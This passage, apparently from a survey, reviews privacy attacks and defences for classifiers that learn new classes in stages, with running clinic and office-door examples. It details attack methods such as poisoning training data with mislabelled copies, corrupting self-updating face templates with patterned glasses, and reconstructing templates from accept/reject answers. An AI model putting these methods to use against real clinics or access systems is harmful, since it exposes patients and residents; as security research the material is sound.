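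All of these studies kept the list of classes fixed, so they did not test a classifier that gains new ones. If the clinic adds a condition in March, the February version has no output for it, and the attacker has no earlier confidence to subtract. The attacker can still compare the two versions on old classes. The March update should keep confidence high for old photographs in the replay buffer and let it fall for the rest, so the comparison might show which old photographs the clinic still stores. This is an inference from how replay works, and it would need an experiment to test it.

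### Working out when a record was in the data

An attacker with a longer series of classifier versions can try to infer when a record was added, which Jagielski and colleagues call entry inference. On CIFAR-10, their attack correctly decided whether a record was in any update, and if so which one, 50.8% of the time with two updates and 38.1% with eight. Random guessing would be right 25% and 6.25% of the time. For a clinic, the date may be more sensitive than membership itself, since it suggests when somebody fell ill.

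In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider records that also leave the data, perhaps because a patient asks the clinic to delete them. They ran image classifiers through 60 updates that each added some records and removed others. The attacker queries every version with the same image and feeds the series of confidence scores to a network that labels each point as an entry, an exit or neither. The attacker trains this network on shadow models that went through similar updates, and never sees the target's weights or data.

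Fu and colleagues score the attack by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of versions marked by the attacker as containing a record that did contain it, and recall is the share of versions containing the record that the attacker marks. F1 was between 71% and 80% on image classifiers. These scores can overstate how much of a record's history the attack recovers, because an attacker who marks every version would score 57% if records are in the data 40% of the time. An ordinary membership test applied to each version separately scored between 57% and 75%. The new attack beat it by 3 to 16 points, depending on the network and the images.

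The attack is less accurate when the attacker lacks some versions of the model. On a small language model, F1 fell from 90.1% with every version to 72.8% with half of them and 48.5% with a quarter. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by withdrawing old versions promptly, as long as nobody has been querying them all along. Fu and colleagues also report that records are easier to date the longer they stay in the data. The measure may account for part of this, because always guessing "member" scores better when records are members more often. The finding is still a concern for old classes, because their stored examples stay in use for as long as the operator replays them.

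Deleting a record can also leak information. In Fu and colleagues' example, the classifier's confidence settled quickly after a record was added to the data but kept fluctuating long after it was removed. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that someone who can query the classifier before and after a deletion may learn whether any given record was in the original training data, including records nobody asked to delete. Removing one patient's photographs may therefore reveal information about her and about other patients.

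### Do old classes leak less as they age?

Forgetting should protect a record from an old class, because the classifier has been updated several times since it trained on that record. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) provides the main evidence, finding that ordinary image, speech and language models became less susceptible to privacy attacks on examples they had not trained on recently. By that reasoning, a photograph the clinic used once in January should be harder to detect in the March version of the classifier than in the January version.

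The clinic, however, is trying to prevent forgetting, with replay or a penalty such as EWC. Whether this keeps the leak open depends on what the network retains. To diagnose new patients, it needs to remember what eczema looks like. To give away the neighbour, it has to respond differently to her photograph than to similar photographs it never saw. A useful measure of the second kind of memory is

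$$m(x)=\Pr[f(x)=y\mid x\in D]-\Pr[f(x)=y\mid x\notin D]$$

This is how much more often the network gets image $x$ right when $x$ was in its training data $D$. It also equals the gap between the TPR and the FPR, for that image, of an attacker who says "member" whenever the classifier's answer is correct. If the value is high, the network has largely memorised the image, often because the image is unusual.

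*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) tracked strongly memorised images through class-incremental learning. Networks with a replay buffer of 500 images forgot them within about two stages, while networks with full access to the old data retained them. Patients with unusual photographs might therefore be less exposed at a clinic with a small buffer than at one that keeps everything, but the experiments measured accuracy, not membership inference. A network may misclassify an old training image and still give its true class a higher probability than if it had never trained on the image, and an attacker who looks at probabilities could exploit that.

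An average over an old class can also hide a high risk to some of the people in it. Suppose the clinic trained on 400 photographs of eczema in January and still replays 40 of them. If an attack finds 20% of the replayed photographs and 0.5% of the others, its TPR for the class is only 2.45%, but the patients in the buffer face 40 times the risk of the rest. The network also trains on those 40 photographs repeatedly, with few others from the same class, which makes it more likely to memorise them.

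Ahamed, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Drift*, measured membership inference as a classifier learned in stages. They grouped the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, split the images into four batches with different mixtures of the original classes, and trained on one batch after another in eight different orders. They report the attack's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random training image gets a higher score than a random image not used in training. The AUC rose and fell with the classifier's accuracy on its training data, even where accuracy on test images changed differently.

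This fits the idea that a network leaks what it has learned to fit closely. It also means that leakage needn't grow steadily with each update, although Ahamed and colleagues define "privacy drift" as a gradual increase. But they report one AUC per stage for old and new data together, so a rise in leakage about the last batch could mask a fall in leakage about the first. Like accuracy, AUC can also be close to 50% when an attacker can identify a few people with near certainty.

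The same caution applies to *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025), which tested task-incremental classifiers after deliberately removing whole tasks. Membership tests scored around 50%, about the same as guessing, for both the proposed method and the methods it was compared against. Successful removal should produce this score, and the framework could plausibly achieve it because it heavily randomises the part of the network that produced the removed task's answers. But since every method scored about the same, the test may be too weak to tell them apart. Ordinary forgetting also differs from deliberate removal, because adding psoriasis to the clinic's classifier does not involve randomising its output for eczema.

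Unlike classifiers with a fixed list of classes, class-incremental networks tend to favour recent classes, so confidence in an old class drops for every image of it, whether or not the network trained on that image. With one threshold for all classes, an attacker would call too many old photographs non-members and too many new ones members, and old classes would look safer than they are. In a direct test of old classes, the experimenter should therefore compare members and non-members of the same class and follow that class from one version of the classifier to the next. The experimenter should also report results for images in the replay buffer separately, and vary the order of the classes so that age isn't confused with difficulty.

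Even a classifier that completely forgets its January training data protects the patients in that data only from attackers who can't access the January version. An attacker who saved that version's outputs at the time, or who has a copy of the network, can still run the membership test on it, because it had not yet forgotten their records.

### What the list of classes gives away

When a classifier learns new classes, its list of possible answers reveals information about the training data, even without a membership test. *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (2024) identifies this list as a leak in its own right. If "leprosy" is added to a clinic's list in March, anybody who can see the list may conclude that the March data included at least one patient with leprosy. In a small town, neighbours might know who that patient is.

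Suppose two versions of the March data differ only in whether they include this one patient. If the clinic takes its list of classes from the data, "leprosy" is on the list only when she is included. An observer who knows everything else about the data can then tell the two versions apart every time, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%. He doesn't need a photograph of her, and private training of the network's weights doesn't help, because the leak comes from the class list.

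Hiding the names of the classes is only a partial remedy. If the service returns a probability for each class, anyone who sees the list grow from 40 numbers to 45 can tell that the operator has added five classes. At the office door, where every class is a person, that reveals how many people joined since the last update. If the names are visible, it also reveals who they are and roughly when they started. Salem and colleagues' attacker needed 10,000 simulated updates to infer the class of one new image from changes in the probabilities, but an attacker can learn the class from a new entry on the list without simulating any updates.

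How much the list of classes reveals about an individual depends on the operator's rule for adding a class. A clinic that waits to add a condition until it has photographs from 200 people with it reveals only that it has many such patients. If the clinic instead publishes a standard list of diagnoses in advance, whether or not it has data for all of them, the list reveals nothing about its patients. The risk is greatest when the operator adds a class as soon as it has data from one person, which is the natural way to run a face classifier.

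### A stolen replay buffer

Membership inference is an attempt to recover, from a network's outputs, a small part of the information that a replay buffer stores directly. An attacker who copies the buffer has a false-positive rate of zero, because every image in it was in the training data. The attacker also doesn't need to have a photograph of the target already, because the buffer contains one, labelled with the target's diagnosis.

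The buffer holds only a sample of the photographs, but with iCaRL that sample is revealing because the program picks typical photographs of each person. The program keeps fewer photographs per person over time, which limits what a thief can get from the office's current buffer, but a backup from January would also include the photographs of Ana that the program has since dropped. If the door unit runs the updates itself, the buffer may be stored on a device that somebody can unscrew from the wall.

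In federated learning, several organisations train one network without pooling their data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies the replay buffer in these systems as a target for attackers who want old data, and finds few defences against leaks from it. Even when hospitals keep patient data out of a central database, the replay buffer can leave stored photographs of patients at each hospital.

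Some methods store a statistical summary instead of images. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) uses these summaries to generate stand-ins for old data, and reports strong resistance to membership inference on three image collections, especially at strict false-positive rates. This is one of the more relevant results for an operator who wants to add classes without keeping photographs, because both the setting and the type of score suit that purpose. However, the result covers only membership inference. An operator would also want to know what a thief could generate from stolen summaries, particularly for a class that contains only one person, where a good summary describes that person's face.

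## Experiments and arguments that link steered predictions to loss of privacy

Khan and colleagues raised a privacy concern based on steered predictions but reported no experiment linking the two. When a stranger alters his photograph so that the office classifier answers "Ana", he chose that answer in advance, so he learns almost nothing about her from it. A loss of privacy requires a further step. He might use Ana's name to get access to her files, or tamper with the training data so that the classifier reveals more about her photographs. He could also measure how hard it is to change the classifier's answer for a photograph, which depends partly on whether that photograph was in the training data.

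### Getting in under somebody else's name

*Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) both warn that a backdoor in a face recognition system can lead to unauthorised access and so to privacy leaks. The argument has two premises, that the attacker can make the system classify his own image as another person and that being recognised as that person gives him access to something private. Whether the second premise holds depends on what the system protects. A stranger who unlocks someone's phone can read their messages, but one who gets through a lobby turnstile may learn nothing about the person he impersonated.

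*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested the first premise on face recognition systems that update themselves. These systems keep a template for each user, which is a set of feature vectors that a fixed neural network computes from the user's photographs. If a new face is close enough to the template, the system accepts it and adds its features to the template, which helps the system recognize users as they age or grow beards. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the camera, but can't see the template or edit it directly.

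The attacker makes coloured glasses that shift his features just far enough towards the victim's for the system to accept him. The system stores the sample, and the template moves a little towards his own face. He comes back with glasses that disguise him less, and repeats this until the system accepts him without glasses.

Suppose the victim enrolled with ten photographs, and the system accepts any face within a distance $T$ of the template's average. If each injected sample lies exactly $T$ from the current average, in the attacker's direction, the first moves the average by $T/11$, the next by $T/12$, and so on. After $k$ injections, the system accepts faces up to this far from the victim's original average:

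$$T\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{10+j}\Big)$$

The system's reach grows to 1.25$T$ after three injections and 1.67$T$ after ten. If a system instead compares a new face with the nearest stored sample, a single injection extends its reach to 2$T$.

Lovisotto and colleagues tried the attack on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim. They counted a success when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. These are the success rates across three networks, in per cent, when the attacker knew the network and every stored sample had equal weight:

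| How the system compares faces | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the template's average | 1–4 | 9–20 | 77–97 |
| With the nearest stored sample | 38–61 | 93–98 | 95–100 |
| With a learned boundary around the template | 6–9 | 35–54 | 81–94 |

The system still accepted the victim about as often as before, so she would have no reason to enrol again. When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, the attack succeeded only 5% to 30% of the time after ten injections. Real attacks would probably be harder still, because the experiment added the glasses to existing photographs. The systems' thresholds were also loose for a lock, with false acceptance rates of roughly 1% to 3%.

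This experiment wasn't class-incremental learning, because the network never changed and no new people joined. But it shows that a steered answer can corrupt a stored record, and that the corrupted record can then give the attacker lasting access. An operator who reuses images from the door camera as training examples exposes the system to a similar attack. iCaRL, which also compares faces with an average, might be slower to corrupt. With 40 photographs instead of ten, the formula gives 1.22$T$ after ten injections. This is only a rough guide, because iCaRL has no fixed threshold and retrains its network.

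A newer attack starts at enrolment, which is closer to what happens when the office adds a class. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) had an accomplice enrol his own face while wearing a specially designed patch. The patch dominates the stored features, so anybody who wears a copy can get in under the accomplice's name. They tested the attack on six face recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, with a highest success rate of 100%. The attackers don't have to impersonate Ana because they use the accomplice's identity with his consent. Any loss of privacy falls on the people whose files are inside. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023) also describes an attack on self-updating fingerprint systems that cut authentication performance by 42.86%, but that figure measures lost reliability, not break-ins.

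For class-incremental learning, experiments support only the first premise of the argument about access, that an attacker can steer predictions into a chosen class, and they support it only in part. Liu and colleagues steered roughly one image in three into a chosen old class after updates, but they used pictures of objects and had full control of the pixels. None of these experiments tested whether a false acceptance exposed anyone's private data.

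### Poisoning that makes one record stand out

An attacker who wants to know whether a clinic trained its classifier on a neighbour's rash photograph may be able to contribute images to the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) found that the attacker should submit several copies of the photograph under the same wrong diagnosis. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because the classifier would then recognise the photograph whether or not the clinic had used it.

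The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the $k$ training images most similar to the one it is given. With $k$ = 3, the attacker adds two exact copies of the neighbour's photograph to the training data, one correctly labelled "eczema" and one labelled "psoriasis", and a slightly altered copy labelled "psoriasis". If the clinic's data include her photograph, the three closest images are the clinic's copy and the attacker's two exact copies, so eczema wins by two votes to one. If they don't, the altered copy is the third closest and psoriasis wins. As long as no other training image is that close, the attacker can tell from a single query whether the clinic's data include her photograph.

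A correctly labelled training photograph has more influence on a neural network when mislabelled copies contradict it. For one picture of a ship, networks that had trained on it gave the correct label at least 99.99% confidence, and networks that had not trained on it gave at least 99.98%, so an attacker could hardly tell them apart. After Tramèr and colleagues added 16 copies with the same wrong label to the training data, confidence in the correct label ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for networks that had trained on the original and from 0% to 2.4% for the rest. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that a network had trained on the original.

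When the experiment was repeated on 250 random CIFAR-10 images, adding eight mislabelled copies of each raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the man initially sees a 1% chance that his neighbour was a patient, a "member" verdict at those average rates raises it to 41% without poisoning and 86% with it. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92% to 88%, but that was with all 250 attacks running at once and up to 4,000 mislabelled images in the data.

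Poisoning increased the privacy risk most for records that had been safe. Among the 5% of images whose membership in the training set was hardest to infer, adding four mislabelled copies of the target image raised the attack's true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. The attacker doesn't need the exact photograph, since using a similar one reduced the rate by a factor of less than 1.6. However, every copy must have the same wrong label, because the attack did worse with different wrong labels than it would have without poisoning.

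If the clinic's service returns only a diagnosis and no confidence, too much poisoning ruins the attack. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) combined Truth Serum's method with an existing label-only attack, and the true-positive rate fell from about 1% to zero, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The poisoned copies of the target had often made the classifier misclassify it whether or not the target was in the training data. Chaudhari and colleagues instead added copies one at a time, stopping once their own classifiers trained without the target misclassified it. On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 1.4 copies per target and raised the true-positive rate to 22.8%. This is the closest link in the evidence between a steered prediction and a privacy leak, but it works only if the attacker doesn't fully control the prediction, because he learns nothing from a prediction that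 is the same whether or not the classifier trained on the target.

An attacker can also expose a whole class, which is nearer to what an attack on an old class would involve. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) gave other images of the target class wrong labels and added them to the training data, at one poisoned image for every ten clean ones. To fit both sets, the network has to memorise individual images of that class. With one network on CIFAR-10, the area under the curve for membership inference rose from 0.60 to 0.93, but the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose only from about 1% to 7%. The gains also mostly disappeared when the attacker took the images from a different collection. Where such an attack does work, *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) points out that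 anybody who can query the classifier can exploit the extra leakage.

All these classifiers trained on the poison and the target together. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on old classes in a classifier that learns in stages, where the timing of the poison could help or hinder the attacker. If the mislabelled copies arrive in January along with the neighbour's photograph, the January snapshot should leak much as Tramèr and colleagues' networks did, though later updates may blur the difference. If the copies arrive in March and the clinic no longer replays her photograph, nothing in the new data supports the right diagnosis. The classifier may then be wrong about her photograph whether or not it once trained on it, which is how poisoning defeated the label-only attack. If her photograph is still in the replay buffer, the classifier trains on it alongside the copies, and the attack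 could work well.

Liu and Ditzler flipped labels to make a classifier fail on an old task. Their method produces almost the same poisoned data, but they measured only accuracy. An experimenter could rerun their attack with and without each target in the first stage of training, and report membership inference results separately for replayed and discarded images.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) involves two rounds of training, with an attacker tampering with a pre-trained model so that it leaks more about the data somebody later trains it on. At the clinic, tampering in January would expose March's patients, so the attack threatens new classes and provides little evidence of a risk to old ones. The paper also calls Truth Serum's assumption strong, because the attacker there must be able to add to the sensitive data. That objection is fair for a clinic that takes its own photographs, but weaker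 where outsiders supply images for updates.

### Reading the boundary

An attacker can also use adversarial examples to measure something, without ever presenting one at the door. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that training images typically lie further from the decision boundary than other images do, so it takes a larger change to alter their label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) turns this into a rule. The attacker estimates

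$$\mathrm{dist}(x,y)=\min_{x'}\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\quad\text{such that } f(x')\neq y$$

and calls the image a member if the distance is above a threshold. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the distance is zero.

In the linear classifier from earlier, with 784 weights of size 0.01, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by 0.28. If a photograph scores 0.4 when the classifier hasn't trained on it and 0.6 when it has, the distances are 1.43 and 2.14, and a threshold of 1.8 separates them. In practice, the distances for training photographs and other photographs overlap heavily, because some photographs are easier to classify than others.

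An attacker who sees only labels, not confidence scores, can start from an image with a different label and move along the boundary towards the target, asking for a label at each step. This takes about 2,500 queries per image, and the results are poor. Chaudhari and colleagues tested a stronger version that uses the network's weights. At a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1% of members, it found 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3.6% on CIFAR-100. *OSLO* (2024) likewise reports that label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle at low false-positive rates. Inaccurate measurement of the distance to the boundary may be part of the problem. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that the usual untargeted search missed the nearest boundary for more than half of the images, and that searching towards every class and comparing each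 image with its neighbours worked better.

Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, suspected that networks have sharp peaks of confidence around their training images, which distance alone would miss. They took the smallest change $\varepsilon$ that fools the network, applied it in $N$ steps, and added up how much the network's highest confidence $\gamma$ moved along the way:

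$$\mathcal{L}_N=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right)-\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right)\right|$$

On CIFAR-10 this gave an area under the curve of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for a distance-based method. Both are close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. The new method needs confidence scores as well as labels.

These experiments also used classifiers that trained once. In class-incremental learning, the premise that members lie further from the boundary may hold less well for old classes, whose margins shrink, as Tamajo and colleagues mention. If the margins of January's training photographs shrink towards those of photographs the network never saw, an attacker will find it harder to tell the two apart. Old classes could then become easier to steer but more private. Photographs in the replay buffer might be an exception, since the network keeps training on them. This is speculative,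 and *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* notes that earlier work connecting forgetting with memorisation used data whose distribution didn't change.

*Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification* (2026) reports a membership test on class-incremental systems that recognise people by how they walk, so each class is a person. Replaying more old data made ordinary methods slightly less vulnerable, which is mild evidence against the idea that replay increases leakage overall. But the experiment did not steer predictions, so it can't show whether steering increases leakage.

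An attacker who can query the part of the system that compares features can learn much more than membership from the decision boundary. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, reconstruct a person's stored face template from accept and reject answers alone, even if the system keeps the template encrypted. When the system accepts any vector within a fixed distance of the template, the accepted region is a sphere with the template at its centre. Three points on a circle determine its centre, and in $d$ dimensions the attacker needs $d+1$ points on the sphere's surface. The attacker finds each point by repeatedly halving the gap between an accepted vector and a rejected one.

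He first needs one accepted vector, which he gets by trying other people's faces until the system makes a mistake. The expected number of queries is

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{FMR}}+P(d+1)$$

where FMR is the false match rate and $P$ is the number of halvings per point. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, 512 dimensions and 20 halvings, that is 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 queries. Rahimi and colleagues reduced the number by over 80% by using a model of what face templates usually look like. They also cite earlier work that turned templates back into pictures of faces.

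Here a false acceptance is the first step towards getting Ana's data. The attack assumes that the attacker can submit feature vectors directly and as often as he likes, so a system that locks after five failed attempts would stop it. It also assumes one fixed template per person. iCaRL's rule is similar enough that a version of the attack seems possible, but its boundaries lie between two people's averages, and each update moves those boundaries.

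### Does steering cause the loss of privacy?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still treat integrity and privacy as separate harms with a shared cause. Adversarial examples and boundary reading both exploit the shape of the same decision boundary, but for different purposes. In the access cases, the classifier controls access to private data, and a stolen key would do as much damage as a fooled classifier. Attacks on integrity can even hinder other attacks. Wang and Luan cite work in which a backdoor made it harder to copy a model through queries, and conclude that such interactions are "not always additive".

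Tramèr and colleagues give the best reply, starting from the computer security principle that there is no privacy without integrity. In cryptography, for example, an attacker who can modify an encrypted message may be able to use the recipient's reactions to decrypt it. A shared cause can't easily explain their experimental result, because they ran the same membership attack on the same targets and changed only whether the training data contained poison. The jump from 7% to 59% is therefore an effect of the tampering. Integrity doesn't guarantee privacy, however, since classifiers leak membership even when nobody has tampered with them or their data.

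*Truth Serum* covers attackers who can write to the training data. Khan and colleagues' attacker changes only the input, so the paper can't support their claim about privacy. That claim requires a system in which a false acceptance leads to private data, as at a locked door or in Rahimi and colleagues' attack. Neither the digit classifiers nor the malware detector that Khan and colleagues used is such a system.

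## Trials of defences against steered predictions

Khan and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a defence for classifiers that learn in stages, and several groups have since tested versions of it. Their methods raise accuracy under attack, but even the best class-incremental classifiers in these trials misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Defences against poisoned updates have had much less testing.

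### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the classifier learns from attacked images that carry the correct labels. Cho and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem, which in the notation used earlier is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For each photograph, the inner part looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the photograph with that change. In the linear classifier from earlier, the worst change lowers a score by 0.784. To keep the score of Ana's altered photograph above zero, training has to raise the score of the unaltered one above 0.784 or shrink the weights to reduce the drop.

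No practical method solves the inner part exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. Cho and colleagues limit changes to 8/255 per pixel and take ten steps, which adds ten gradient computations to every weight update. The classifier learns to resist changes within that limit, but there is no particular reason to expect it to resist larger changes or other kinds, such as patterned glasses.

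### Why updates undo the training

A classifier that forgets a class also forgets how to resist attacks on images of that class. When Cho and colleagues applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each, without storing images from earlier stages, the final network scored 19.0% on clean images and 16.3% under AutoAttack. A network that recognised only the last two of the ten classes would score at most 20%.

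Adversarial training also worsens forgetting. Mi and colleagues measured how far clean accuracy on earlier stages fell from its peak. With plain replay, adversarial training increased the average fall from 60.0 to 80.6 points when 200 images were stored, and from 15.4 to 37.7 points when 5,120 were stored.

They trace this to the way training on attacked images lowers the scores of old classes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training pushes down the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability that the network gives it. Suppose March's network gives an unaltered photograph of Chloe a 2% chance of being Ana, and an attack raises this to 60%. Training on the attacked photograph then pushes Ana's score down thirty times as hard. This is the right correction for Chloe's photograph, but the network uses the same weights for photographs of Ana, so it may now give those a lower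 score for Ana too. Training on the few photographs of Ana in the replay buffer pushes her score back up, but often not enough.

A small buffer also makes the network overfit the few images stored in it. Mi and colleagues found that the overfitted network's gradients pointed in quite different directions from those of a network trained adversarially on all classes at once, though the difference shrank as the buffer grew. PGD follows the overfitted network's gradients, so the attacked images it produces for training may be far from the most damaging ones.

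Cho and colleagues add that adversarial training normally makes the loss change slowly around each image, but that later stages make it change quickly again around images of old classes.

### Blending old and new images

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to preserve the boundaries between old and new classes. Their method, TABA, builds on iCaRL with adversarial training. On each pass through the data, the program attacks the images and records which ones the network then misclassifies, since these probably lie near a boundary. For the next pass, it blends misclassified images from the replay buffer with misclassified images of new classes, using 45% to 55% of each, and blends their labels in the same proportion. For example, an equal blend of Ana and Chloe is labelled "half Ana, half Chloe". The program then attacks the blends and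 also trains on them.

The buffer still holds the typical images that iCaRL selects. When Bai and colleagues also stored some boundary images in it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 16.7% to 10.9%.

With 2,000 stored images and five stages, TABA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.7% to 19.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.0% to 11.2% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose from 60.4% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 46.7% to 45.2% on CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, iCaRL scored 67.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 58.3% on clean CIFAR-100 images, but zero on both datasets under AutoAttack. All the defended networks scored higher under PGD with seven steps, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. TABA scored 38.4% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, almost twice its score under AutoAttack.

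Cho and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit when they rebuilt TABA from its description, as they had no public code. On CIFAR-10, equal blending gave 40.5% clean accuracy and 18.5% under AutoAttack. Reducing the old image's share to zero, which removes the blending, gave 59.9% and 24.2%. Adversarially trained iCaRL, without any of TABA's additions, did slightly better under attack, at 25.9%. Unpublished training details may explain some of the disagreement, but until somebody reproduces the original result, an operator has little reason to choose TABA.

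### Keeping the old network's response to attacks

Cho and colleagues' own method, FLAIR, tries to stop the new classes from interfering with the old ones. In a simplified form, its training loss is

$$\ell\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(x'),f_{t-1}(x')\big)+\beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t,\Delta f_{t-1}\big),\qquad \Delta f_t=f_t(x')-f_t(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $x'$ is its attacked version, and $f_{t-1}$ is the previous snapshot. The first term trains only the outputs for the new classes, so an attacked photograph of Chloe no longer directly lowers Ana's score. The second term keeps the old outputs close to the previous snapshot's outputs for the same attacked image, much as LwF does with clean images.

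The third term compares how much an attack moves each network's answers, using a difference measure $D$. For a small change $\delta$, the movement is approximately

$$\Delta f_t\approx\nabla f_t(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_t(x)\,\delta$$

where $H_t$ describes the curvature of the network's output. By matching the movements, the program preserves the old network's slope and curvature without having to compute the curvature, which would be expensive. If an attack hardly moved February's answers, it should hardly move March's. A variant called FLAIR+ also trains on randomly altered copies of the images, a technique called augmentation, because adversarial training needs a lot of data.

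These are results with 2,000 stored images, in per cent. Every method in the table includes adversarial training, and the attack is AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 57.8 | 25.9 | 36.5 | 8.2 | 76.5 | 17.1 |
| iCaRL with augmentation | 55.4 | 26.6 | 34.8 | 13.6 | 79.8 | 32.1 |
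| TABA, as rebuilt | 59.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 7.2 | 60.3 | 12.0 |
| FLAIR | 63.8 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 13.5 | 80.8 | 29.8 |
| FLAIR+ | 61.3 | 30.1 | 38.0 | 14.4 | 83.8 | 40.1 |

FLAIR+ has the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets, but its lead varies. On CIFAR-100, augmentation alone brings iCaRL to within a point of FLAIR+ under attack, though its clean accuracy is lower. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, FLAIR+ is still eight points ahead. Accuracy under attack gets very low as the number of classes grows, and on a dataset with 200 classes, FLAIR+ scored 7.8% and iCaRL without augmentation scored 3.5%.

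Average accuracy can also hide losses on old classes. With augmentation, the replay method LUCIR scored 29.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, almost the same as FLAIR+. But accuracy under PGD on earlier stages fell by 56.5 points with LUCIR and 12.5 with FLAIR+ between the time each stage was learned and the end of training. LUCIR's remaining accuracy is probably concentrated in the newest classes, so an operator who wants to protect January's staff should prefer FLAIR+.

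### Reducing the push on old classes

Mi and colleagues address the same interference within plain replay. Before computing the loss, they subtract more from the scores of old classes than from those of new ones. Suppose an attack on Chloe's photograph has brought Ana's score level with Chloe's, so that the network gives each of them 50%. Subtracting 3 more from Ana's score than from Chloe's lowers Ana's probability to about 5% and makes the downward push on her score about ten times weaker. For Ana's stored photographs, the same adjustment strengthens the downward push on Chloe's score.

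Their method also changes which images go into the buffer. While making each attacked training image, the program counts how many of ten PGD steps fool the network, and it stores only images with a count below five. Bai and colleagues had tried the opposite, storing boundary images, without success. The evidence for the new selection rule is weak. Adding it to the score adjustment raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 18.6% to 19.8%, with standard deviations of almost two points across three runs, and using it alone gave no improvement.

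The whole method worked with two forms of adversarial training. One is the standard form and the other, TRADES, trains on clean images while also penalising differences between the network's answers to clean and attacked versions. These are the results for class-incremental learning, in per cent:

| Dataset and stored images | Training | Clean, before | Clean, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
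|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | Standard | 28.2 | 35.7 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | TRADES | 22.4 | 43.3 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | Standard | 61.9 | 64.3 | 26.7 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | Standard | 18.8 | 31.9 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | TRADES | 9.5 | 28.7 | 5.0 | 11.0 |

Most of the improvement is in clean accuracy. "Before" means replay with adversarial training, so the method recovers some, but not all, of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Without that training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.3% with 5,120 stored images.

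Nobody seems to have compared this method directly with FLAIR+, but the two studies used similar networks, the same stages and the same attack limit on CIFAR-100. Their results for plain replay with standard adversarial training were also close, at 7.0% and 6.8% under AutoAttack with 2,000 stored images. FLAIR+ reached 14.4% in the same test, so it looks like the stronger method.

Mi and colleagues' changes add almost no training time. In their supplementary material, they report 358 seconds per pass through a stage's data with the changes and 356 without. Joint training, which uses all the classes at once, took 1,787 seconds per pass, but it did far better on CIFAR-10, with 50.9% under PGD against 31.3% for the best staged network. An operator who can retrain from scratch and is allowed to keep every photograph therefore has a better defence than either group's method.

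### Has the attacker taken the defence into account?

PGD and AutoAttack both use the defended network's own weights in these trials, so Cho and colleagues and Mi and colleagues tested against an attacker with good access. Mi and colleagues also tailored an attack to their defence by applying the same score adjustment while making the attacked images, but it was mostly weaker than the ordinary attack. On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, the defended network scored 41.8% under the tailored AutoAttack and 18.4% under the ordinary one. A sensible attacker would use the ordinary version, so the higher figure is not evidence that the defence withstands an attacker who knows how it works.

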